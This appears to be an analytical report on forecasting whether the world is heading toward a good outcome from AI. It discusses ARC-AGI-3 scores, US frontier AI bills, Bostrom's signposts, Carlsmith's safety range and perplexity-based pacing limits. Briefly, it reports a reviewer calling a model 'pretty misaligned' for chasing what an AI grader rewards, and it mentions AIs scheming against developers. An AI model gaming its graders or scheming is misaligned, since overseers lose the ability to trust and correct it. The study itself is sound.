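# Can we forecast progress toward a good outcome from AI?

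## What a forecast of progress toward a good outcome would measure

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and when. For example, forecasters estimate the year in which a machine will match people across a wide range of tasks, or the score that the best model will reach on a test by a given date. This report calls these *capability forecasts*. Forecasters have done much less work on *position forecasts*, which estimate how likely the world, as it stands, is to reach a good long-run outcome from the development of advanced AI, and whether that likelihood is rising or falling. People often confuse the two.

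Capability forecasts are easy to find. By July 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast the date of the first "weakly general" AI system on Metaculus, an online platform that collects and combines forecasts. Their median answer was 3 September 2027, more than nine months earlier than the previous month's median of 23 June 2028. That shift does not show whether or how the chance of a good outcome changed.

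Position forecasts are scarcer. In *Design sketches* (2026), the research group Forethought explains why someone might want them. It says that the world is heading toward advanced AI "with very little understanding of the precise trajectory we're on", and that this makes serious mistakes more likely.

### A fast measure and a slow one

Capability scores can rise quickly, as they did on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark puts an AI system into small turn-based puzzle games on a coloured grid without instructions or a stated goal, so the system has to work out the rules and how to win by playing. Its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people playing the same game for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that people can solve every game and that the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The foundation's running table, *Results*, lists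 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July, GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September and GPT-6.2 at 100% on 17 November.

Part of that climb came from the test setup. A model plays through a harness, the software that passes it each frame of the game and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. An adapted harness preserves its reasoning between moves and compresses long sessions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. The most widely shared comparison put that 99.9% next to GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this mistake in TNW's own earlier coverage. OpenAI had already shown how much the setup matters in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled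 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness, compared with 100% on the adapted one. On the standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 7.8% to 70.3% in a little over four months. Those are the right figures to extrapolate from, and they still show very fast progress.

Legislation bears more directly on the outcome, and it has moved more slowly. In the United States, two members of Congress proposed the original FRONTIER Act, a bill on audits and incident reporting for the most advanced models, on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. By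 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of them is law. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, whereas ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly unsolved to solved in eight months.

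The world's position may have got worse over those months, but the comparison does not establish that it did. Statutes are only one kind of safeguard. The same article by Hashim and colleagues reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise an approval process the administration already uses. A count of enacted laws would be zero and miss both. The bills also changed in substance. The July version of the FRONTIER Act aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with a national standard, whereas none of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. Whether that is an improvement depends on which rules would do more good, which a count of bills does not measure.

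The capability score also has a gap, because a model can do superbly on ARC-AGI-3 and still be unsafe. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave his impression of GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but also "pretty misaligned", with a habit of chasing whatever an AI grader would reward. The same review quotes the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which reported that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best, with much of the gain coming from tasks where it asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Observers could have reached opposite conclusions about whether the model was a step toward a good outcome.

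### A race with nine possible results

An invented example shows exactly how capability differs from position. Suppose that a dangerous AI capability arrives in 2, 4 or 8 years, and that adequate safeguards arrive in 3 years, in 7 years or never. The three possibilities for each are equally likely, and the two timings are independent, so learning one gives no information about the other. The outcome is good if the safeguards come first.

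That gives nine equally likely pairs. If the capability arrives in 2 years, safeguards are always too late. If it arrives in 4 years, safeguards come first only if they take 3. If it arrives in 8 years, they come first if they take 3 or 7. Safeguards come first in three of the nine pairs, so the probability of a good outcome is 1/3.

Suppose forecasters learn that AI is progressing twice as fast as they thought, so the capability will come in 1, 2 or 4 years. If safeguards stay on their old timetable, they will arrive first only if they take 3 years and the capability takes 4. The probability drops to 1/9. But safeguards might speed up too, for instance because safety researchers use the new AI systems in their work. If safeguards also came twice as fast, they would arrive in 1.5 years, in 3.5 years or never, and the probability would return to 1/3.

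| What changes | Capability arrives (years) | Safeguards arrive (years) | Chance safeguards come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 4 or 8 | 3, 7 or never | 1/3 |
| Capability twice as fast | 1, 2 or 4 | 3, 7 or never | 1/9 |
| Both twice as fast | 1, 2 or 4 | 1.5, 3.5 or never | 1/3 |
| Safeguards twice as fast | 2, 4 or 8 | 1.5, 3.5 or never | 5/9 |

A capability forecaster who expects the dangerous capability in 1, 2 or 4 years publishes the same dates whether the position is 1/9 or 1/3. Someone who knows only that the position is 1/3 also cannot work out the capability dates, because that figure fits 1, 2 or 4 years as well as 2, 4 or 8 years.

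Adding a second forecast, for the safeguards, helps but is not enough. The original dates show why, once we drop the assumption that they are independent. If a capability at 2 years always comes with safeguards at 3, a capability at 4 with safeguards at 7, and a capability at 8 with no safeguards at all, then safeguards never come first and the position is 0. If instead 2 goes with never, 4 with 3, and 8 with 7, safeguards come first two times in three and the position is 2/3. Every date still has a one in three chance, so the separate forecasts have not changed, yet the position can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A position forecaster therefore needs a view on how the two processes depend on each other, which is probably the hardest part to get data on.

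Forecasters have tried to answer questions like this. *Will the control problem be solved*, on Metaculus, asks whether the problem of keeping very capable AI under human control will be solved before the creation of "weak" artificial general intelligence. In December 2024 the combined forecast of 211 people was 1%. That figure is old, and it doesn't imply a 99% chance of disaster, because people might solve the problem after building weakly general AI, or get by with partial measures.

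The toy race also treats danger and safety as single events, when both come in degrees. A more realistic version would compare a developer's capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built or deployed) with its safety range (the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely).

### Good by which standard

"Safeguards come first" is a low standard for a good outcome. Much of the writing on AI risk uses a similar standard, avoiding *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A world could avoid existential catastrophe and still be far worse than it could have been. There is no agreed higher standard. In *Macrostrategy research*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes that society has no concrete picture of a great future and no agreement on how to judge outcomes. It lists whether to focus on avoiding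 bad outcomes as an open question.

The standard for a good outcome can affect whether a forecast rises or falls, as well as by how much. Suppose there is a 1/3 chance that safeguards come first and catastrophe is avoided, and half of those worlds go on to an excellent future. The chance of an excellent future is then 1/6. A government proposes strict and lasting controls on AI that would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 1/2, but only a quarter of the surviving worlds would become excellent, so the chance of an excellent future would fall to 1/8. Two forecasters who agree on all of these numbers would still disagree about whether the proposal is progress if one measures the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the other measures the chance of an excellent future.

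### Why feedback is scarce

Nobody can measure the long-run outcome today, so every position forecast relies on a *proxy*, something observable now that stands in for that outcome. Benchmark scores, enacted laws and expert opinions can all serve as proxies. A proxy is useful only while it is correlated with the outcome. The correlation can be weak from the start or weaken later, for example when developers begin training models to score well on a benchmark.

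Forecasters also need questions that *resolve*, which means that someone can settle them as true or false by stated criteria. "Will the SAFE AI Act become law by the end of 2027?" is such a question. "Will AI go well?" would first need criteria for what counts as going well, and the more precise question may leave out part of what the vague one covered. Forethought sketches an automated forecasting tool that would translate a loose question into several precise ones and then warn the user how the answers might diverge from what the user had in mind.

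Once questions resolve, other people can check a forecaster's *calibration*. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability will happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and a position forecast about AI is a single forecast. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of a good outcome at 1/3 and a pessimist puts it at 1/9. Over 90 independent questions of this kind, the optimist would expect about 30 good outcomes and the pessimist about 10, and the results would show which of them was closer. A single question provides very little evidence. A bad outcome would favour the pessimist by only 4 to 3, because the pessimist gave it a probability of 8/9 and the optimist 2/3. A good outcome would favour the optimist by 3 to 1. Neither result would show that either forecaster was well calibrated.

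The result also comes too late to inform the decisions the forecast was meant to guide, and if the bad outcome is extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecast. Forethought describes a milder version of this problem for written scenarios, since nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Before then, researchers can test a method on past situations, compare its output with expert judgement, or use the parts of a scenario that resolve early to decide how much to trust the rest. Forethought says none of these fully settles whether a scenario captures real dynamics or is just a coherent story. A good record on short-term questions is some evidence of skill, but it is much less certain how far that skill carries over to forecasts spanning decades.

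A *conditional forecast*, the probability a forecaster gives one event assuming another has happened, can provide some information sooner. In the toy race with its original dates, if the dangerous capability has not arrived after two years, the remaining dates are 4 and 8 years. The chance that safeguards come first is 1/3 for the 4-year date and 2/3 for the 8-year date, so the position rises to 1/2. If the capability does arrive at two years, the position is 0. The question "Will it arrive within two years?" resolves early, and either answer changes the forecast substantially.

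The forecast has a 2/3 chance of ending up at 1/2 and a 1/3 chance of ending up at 0, which averages out to 1/3, the starting forecast. Any consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. So forecasters cannot expect their own forecasts to drift upward. If they think they will be more hopeful next year, they should be more hopeful now. A forecast of the world's position improves only when the news since the last forecast was better than expected. The slow pace of US legislation in 2026 therefore lowers a position forecast only if the forecaster expected Congress to move faster, and the jump on ARC-AGI-3 matters only to the extent that it was a surprise.

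Conditional forecasts have two weaknesses. Only the condition resolves early, so the forecaster's claim that the position would then be 1/2 remains untested. Conditional forecasts also do not measure cause and effect. A forecaster might be more hopeful if the SAFE AI Act passes mainly because its passage would be evidence that the government takes the danger seriously. If a campaigner pushed the bill through an indifferent Congress, its passage would not justify all of that extra hope.

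### Four questions for any method

Attempts at position forecasting come from fields that have little else in common, and four questions make it possible to compare them:

1. What does the method observe?
2. What links the observation to the long-run outcome?
3. Can anyone test that link?
4. Could anyone act on the reading?

ARC-AGI-3 does very well on observation, since anyone with access to the model and the harness can repeat the measurement. Its link to a good outcome is unclear, because higher scores might bring the dangerous capability nearer, or the safeguards, or both, and these possibilities move the position in the toy race in different directions. No test so far shows which effect is larger. A government that sees the score jump learns that it may have less time than it thought, but little about how to use that time.

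The status of the three bills is just as easy to observe. Its link to a good outcome rests on the argument that a regulator that can block a release will prevent some disasters. Researchers can test this argument only indirectly, by studying how regulators have performed in other dangerous industries or, if one of the bills passes, by checking whether the new regulator finds faults that developers had missed. Acting on this measure is much easier. A legislator who thinks 18 months is too long to wait for most of the SAFE AI Act to take effect can propose an earlier date.

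## Nick Bostrom's signposts for the long-term future

In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed an idea from computer chess to ask which quantities someone should track when they cannot observe the outcome itself. Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford at the time, gave the talk at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

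### How a chess program scores an unfinished game

A perfect chess player would follow every line of play to the end of the game and pick the first move that leads to the best result. No computer can do this, because the number of lines grows exponentially with each move. A chess program therefore looks some way ahead, perhaps a dozen turns, and stops. It scores the positions it has reached with an *evaluation function*, a formula that is quick to compute and gives a rough idea of how good each position is. On the slides for the talk, Bostrom writes a typical one as:

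score = (c₁ × material) + (c₂ × mobility) + (c₃ × king safety) + (c₄ × centre control) + …

Material is the value of a player's pieces compared with the opponent's, with a pawn conventionally worth 1 and a queen 9. Mobility is how freely the pieces can move. Each c is a weight. If material has a weight of 1 and each available move a weight of 0.1, then a capture that wins a pawn but leaves the player with 15 fewer available moves changes the score by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the program will look for a better move.

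Economists score public policy similarly, by adding up GDP, employment, equality and the state of the environment. These factors are much easier to work with than moral goodness and usually correlate with it, though their sum isn't the same thing.

Bostrom begins with a simpler goal for humanity's whole future, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this *maxipok* and presents it as a rule of thumb that will sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, someone who feared a future of extreme and lasting suffering might accept a slightly higher risk of extinction to make that future less likely.

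Maxipok can also favour a safer but worse future, as in the earlier example of strict and lasting controls on AI. In a similar case from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but would make the future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. Following maxipok would mean forming this government, even though the loss outweighs the gain. The rule would be safe to follow if nearly all futures were either excellent or close to worthless, because then almost all that would matter is which group we ended up in. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this is unlikely, since a stable dictatorship, for example, could be almost any degree of good or bad.

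Maxipok is still too distant a goal to guide most decisions, so Bostrom looks for things that would raise the chance of an OK outcome. He suggests wisdom, coordination and the order in which technologies arrive. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which can't hover for long but would be stable on the launch pad or in space. The best future would probably need very advanced technology, along with enough insight to avoid accidents and enough coordination to avoid war. We may want the insight and coordination to come before some of the technology. This leads to what Bostrom calls *differential technological development*, the principle of slowing down technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it.

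### Visible from afar, with a sign we can trust

A signpost is a broad quantity for which we can say whether more or less would be better for the long run. Bostrom calls the better direction its *sign*. He sets aside whether anyone can change the quantity, because he thinks it helps to know which direction is good before asking how to bring about the change.

A useful signpost has to be visible from afar, meaning that we can tell whether a particular action increases or decreases it. We also need strong reasons to believe that more of it is good, or that more of it is bad. Expected value, the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes, isn't visible enough. More of it is better by definition, but working out whether a new AI regulator would increase it is as hard as the original problem. The number of people in a room is easy to see and change, but nobody has a strong reason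 to think that a fuller room makes the long-run future better or worse.

Bostrom offered twelve tentative signposts that fall somewhere between these extremes:

| Signpost | More or faster? | Bostrom's comment or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | No | Brings AI sooner and lowers the skill needed to build it |
| Whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) | Probably no | His research group disagreed |
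| Biological cognitive enhancement | Yes | A best guess |
| Artificial intelligence | No | A little slower than the default |
| Lead of the front-runner in AI | Yes | Leaves room to slow down for safety at the end |
| Solutions to the AI control problem | Yes | One of his institute's focus areas |
| Effective altruism movement | Yes | Looks good in many ways |
| International peace and cooperation | Yes | Looks good |
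| Synthetic biology | Probably no | Possible existential risks, but could help cognitive enhancement |
| Nanotechnology | No | Looks bad |
| Economic growth | Unknown | Informed people disagree |
| Prevention of small and medium-scale catastrophes | Unknown | A small disaster might prompt better safeguards |

Most people would readily call both of the unknowns good. Preventing a small pandemic saves lives, but the pandemic might have pushed governments into preparations that would stop a much worse one. Preventing a medium-sized catastrophe that would bring down civilisation is harder still to judge, because it depends on whether people would recover and whether they would be more careful afterwards.

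Bostrom's list gives the direction of each signpost's effect but not its size. If AI progress speeds up and international cooperation also improves, the list can't show whether the world's prospects are better or worse overall. It would show an overall direction only if every signpost changed for the better or every one changed for the worse, and even then it wouldn't give a probability.

### Computing power since 2014

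Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures something close to Bostrom's hardware signpost. Its *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled faster, every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If Bostrom is right that faster hardware progress is bad, the world has been moving in the wrong direction.

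It has moved more slowly than some people might have expected, though. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023. A forecaster who expected that rate to continue for two more years would have predicted additions 36 times as large, but growth of 2.5 times a year makes them only about 6 times as large. For that forecaster, the actual figures are mildly good news. The figures also cover more than Bostrom asked about, because sales rise when companies spend more as well as when chips get better.

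The sign still looks right to me in the sense that matters here: faster hardware leaves less time to prepare. 

Bostrom's argument about skill needs updating because abundant chips may let novices run very good models, even though they have not let novices build the best ones. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of only four months.

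Bostrom later gave another reason to worry about hardware in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he warns that if a pause stopped AI development while chips kept improving, developers could make a sudden and dangerous jump when the pause ended. Hardware growth therefore affects whether slower AI is good, and a formula that adds separate terms with fixed weights would not capture this.

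### The leader's lead

Bostrom wanted the leading AI team to be "many years ideally" ahead of the next one. The lead has shrunk since the first chatbots became popular. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into an index of model capability, and OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top spot has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In Epoch's table, two of the top models of mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 161.29 and 161.00, a gap many times smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

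These figures describe released models, but Bostrom asked about teams. A company keeps its lead when its own newer model takes the top spot, and it may be further ahead with a model it hasn't released. The gap between countries is larger, but still far short of "many years". According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed US ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14.

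The case for a longer lead is still fairly strong. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe how a race can lead developers to spend less on safety research and refuse delays for testing. A leader with time to spare can "burn" some of its lead by taking time for extra precautions. Bostrom (2026) considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up.

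The same paper suggests that even a short lead could be valuable. It assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of general human-level work, because they can then study the system itself. This burst lasts perhaps weeks to months, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. A seven-week lead would cover part of the burst.

But a lead helps only if the leader uses it for safety, and the more powerful the technology, the more dangerous it is for one group to control it. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends spreading power so that no single country or company predominates. Bostrom is probably still right to count a lead as favorable for avoiding catastrophe, provided the leader is cautious, but it is much less certain that a lead favors an excellent future.

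### Whether slower AI is still better

In 2014 Bostrom wanted AI to arrive a little later than it would by default. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has called for a much longer delay, with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) held off until 2040.

Bostrom's 2026 paper looks more favourable to speed, but it uses a different standard, counting only the interests of people alive today, who will otherwise die of ageing and disease. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If launching it has probability x of killing everyone, launching immediately increases their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

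Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the launch safer. In the paper's basic model, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years when the risk starts at 50% and about eight months when it starts at 20%. In later versions of the model, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The mathematician Haggstrom calls this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

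The paper doesn't show that the 2014 judgment of faster AI was wrong. Maxipok gives great weight to future generations, a perspective Bostrom leaves for later work. He also notes his earlier finding that, from that perspective, very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. So two people could agree on every date and every risk and still disagree about whether faster AI is good or bad.

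Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn try to avoid such disagreements with a "vector field". They look for changes of direction that people with many different values would want if superintelligence were coming, such as more effort to prevent failures of global coordination. Like the signposts, the vector field gives directions from where the world is now, whereas MacAskill's "viatopia" describes an intermediate state to aim for.

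### Humanity has no finished games

The weights in a chess program come from the experience of strong players or from machine learning. To learn them, a programmer can take positions from millions of finished games, record the features of each position and who won, and adjust the weights until the score predicts the winner as well as possible. If players who control the centre win no more often than others, the weight for controlling the centre goes down.

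Economists can learn from data how much weight to give a signpost only if they already know the long-term result in some cases. No such case exists for the size of the leader's lead in a technological race, because humanity's long-term future hasn't happened yet. Historians can study whether earlier races made people careless, but they can't see how those races affected the very long run.

Bostrom explains that ordinary life is easier to plan because billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a successful career and have received a lot of feedback, whereas someone who cares about the next billion years has had almost none.

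Chess also has fixed rules, and the same kinds of endgame keep coming up. A king that should hide early in the game can become a useful attacker near the end, and programs can learn when to give its safety less weight. A world with superintelligence may have no close precedent. The chess analogy explains well why we need proxies, but it gives no reason to trust any particular one. Bostrom's signposts rest on arguments, and their reliability depends on whether those arguments have left anything out.

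### How one more argument can reverse a sign

Bostrom calls an argument or fact a *crucial consideration* if taking it into account would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts. For example, a hiker who is carefully adjusting course by compass might notice that the magnet has come loose, which makes all the fine adjustments worthless. A *deliberation ladder* is a series of crucial considerations about the same goal that point in alternating directions.

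His main example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a very small scale:

1. Fund it, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it, because it could lead to new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because someone will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there before irresponsible ones.
4. Don't add funding, because the responsible people are already ahead, and going faster would leave less time to prepare.
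5. Fund it now, because nobody will prepare seriously until a major project begins, and a project that begins earlier will take longer to finish.
6. Oppose funding, because superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology but not the other way round, so it is better for superintelligence to come first.
7. Don't oppose funding, because that would alienate the scientists whose help is needed to make the technology safer.

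Someone who stopped at step 5 would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether nanotechnology is good from someone who stopped at step 6, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that step 7 is the last. Further considerations can also reverse the assessment of very small actions. He imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list to save everyone time. If the list's main long-run effect is to speed up AI slightly, it may have made the world worse in expectation.

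A version of this problem arises in chess programs. A program that stops searching just after its queen takes a defended pawn counts a gain of one pawn and misses the opponent's next move, which captures the queen. Programmers deal with this through *quiescence search*, which keeps following captures until the position settles. Bostrom's slides mention the technique, but there is no similar way to tell when an argument about the long-term future has settled.

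### Acting when the sign is in doubt

Bostrom says he has no crisp answer, and offers some partial remedies. One is to assume that a new argument changes the expected value of an action by less than it first appears to, because other arguments may follow. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that three considerations remain undiscovered, and each independently has a 20% chance of reversing the sign of the expected value without changing its size. The current sign then has about a 61% chance of being the final one, and the expected benefit of acting on it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of what it seemed.

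He also advises against hasty action, especially if it is irreversible, and recommends more research to find the missing considerations. That advice is harder to follow when waiting also causes irreversible harm. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a badly designed pause could become permanent.

Bostrom suggests handling doubts about values by imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, then doing whatever the delegates would agree on after bargaining. Someone whose conclusions about how to do good keep changing might also give more weight to nearer, more ordinary goals until those conclusions settle.

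His last suggestion is to build civilisation's capacity to think wisely about these questions, with more emphasis on using power well than on gaining more of it. He considers this robustly desirable but accepts that another crucial consideration could show that this, too, is a mistake.

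## Describing a good intermediate state: Carlsmith's safety range and MacAskill's viatopia

Bostrom's signposts give directions from wherever the world is now. Another approach is to describe a state that people could reach fairly soon and that would make a good long-run outcome much more likely. A forecaster could then estimate how close the world is to that state, which should be easier than predicting the next million years. The philosophers Joe Carlsmith and William MacAskill have each proposed such a state. Carlsmith's is about keeping control of AI, while MacAskill's covers society as a whole.

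### Keeping the frontier inside the range

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, starts with a single AI developer and ranks AI systems by power on a single scale. The developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed. Its safety range covers the AIs it could build or deploy safely, by which Carlsmith mainly means without losing control of them. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. To build superintelligence safely, the developer must extend the range to include superintelligence and refrain from building it until then.

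Three "security factors" determine whether this works:

- **Safety progress** extends the range. Examples are better control over an AI's motives and tighter limits on what a misbehaving AI could do.
- **Risk evaluation** tracks the frontier and the range, and forecasts where the next step in development would put them.
- **Capability restraint** slows, stops or redirects development to keep it inside the range. It includes a company's own caution as well as agreements, laws and limits on computing power.

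Carlsmith compares the problem to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Even excellent safety progress won't be enough without both risk evaluation and capability restraint.

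Each developer has its own frontier and safety range, and one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose one company is 10 points inside its range and another is 5 points outside. The average is 2.5 points inside, even though the second company is already building unsafe systems.

### Bad news about the problem and bad news about us

Carlsmith separates how hard the problem is from how well people respond to it. The "problem profile" is the difficulty fixed by nature, including which kinds of training lead an AI to scheme against its developers. The "competence profile" is the range of difficulties we could cope with. We might cope by getting the main benefits of superintelligence without losing control, or by giving up some of those benefits to keep control.

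The overall chance of coping is a weighted average. For each level of difficulty, multiply the chance that we face it by the chance that we would cope with it, then add the results. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Difficulty | Chance we face it | Chance we cope with it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 95% |
| Moderate | 40% | 60% |
| Hard | 20% | 10% |

The total is 38% + 24% + 2% = 64%. If better research raises the chance of coping with a moderate problem to 80%, the total rises to 72%. If an experiment then rules out the easy case, leaving a 2/3 chance of a moderate problem and a 1/3 chance of a hard one, the total falls to about 57%.

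The position forecast has dropped by seven points even though people became more competent. A government that saw only the total might abandon a policy that was working, and would learn more if the forecaster published the two columns separately.

### Reading the gap

In Carlsmith's model, we would measure the world's position by the gap between the frontier and the top of the safety range, and by how fast that gap is changing. Suppose the frontier is at 60 and rises by 10 points a year, while the top of the range is at 70 and rises by 6. The gap is 10 points and shrinks by 4 a year, so the frontier will leave the range in two and a half years.

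The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the range ends at 70. If forecasters know only that it ends somewhere between 55 and 85, the frontier may already be 5 points outside the range, or it may have more than six years left inside it.

Developers can measure the frontier fairly well because they can test systems that exist. The safety range is harder to measure because it depends on what would happen if someone built a system that doesn't exist yet. A record without catastrophes is weak evidence of safety, because even if each new generation of AI carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, there would be a 59% chance of getting through five generations without one. Measuring the range also requires a standard for "safely", such as a maximum acceptable probability of losing control, and a stricter standard makes the range smaller.

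Risk evaluation causes a further difficulty because it is one of the three security factors and also the only way to assess how secure a civilisation is. A civilisation that evaluates risk badly is less secure and less likely to notice that it is.

The speed of the frontier is also hard to extrapolate, because it depends partly on what rivals expect each other to do. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines a race between two countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk if the rival is rushing too, but raises it by 40 percentage points if the rival is holding back. Each country may want to do whatever the other does, so both racing and restraint can be stable. A change in expectations could slow the frontier sharply even if the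 technology stayed the same.

Governments could also lose the ability to slow AI before they decide to do so. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that would make restraint harder even for a government that wanted it. A forecaster who tracked only actual slowdowns would miss this loss.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026, two leading developers began to discuss limits much like those in Carlsmith's model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree on common limits based on *perplexity* and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

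On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader case for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Stephen Downes quotes the essay's two principles in a commentary with the same title (2026): the limits should evolve, and progress past each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits. That seems too harsh, but if a limit rises after each successful demonstration, its strictness depends on how demanding the demonstration is.

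Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first stage of its training. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

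These figures leave out much of what has made models more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to models that reason at length before answering. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. So even if we could accurately forecast that a model will reach 0.70 next year, we would know little about what the model could do.

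Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. In Kaplan's example, reported in Chinese by 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

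Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could worsen a model's loss without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick but might miss a subtler one. The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

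Larsen and his co-authors, who work at the AI Futures Project, still think the limit would do more good than harm. They see it as a first standard that developers and auditors could improve. Their larger worry is that companies would stockpile better training methods and then jump ahead if the limit ended, which is similar to Bostrom's worry about chips during a pause.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence on how much a limit would slow AI down. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

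Under the central estimate, the frontier in the earlier example would rise by 5.2 points a year instead of 10. The safety range rises by 6, so the gap between them would slowly widen. If the frontier instead rose at 75% of its original rate, or 7.5 points a year, the gap would keep shrinking. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the most advanced closed models. Under a real limit, developers would also put more effort into the kinds of training it doesn't restrict.

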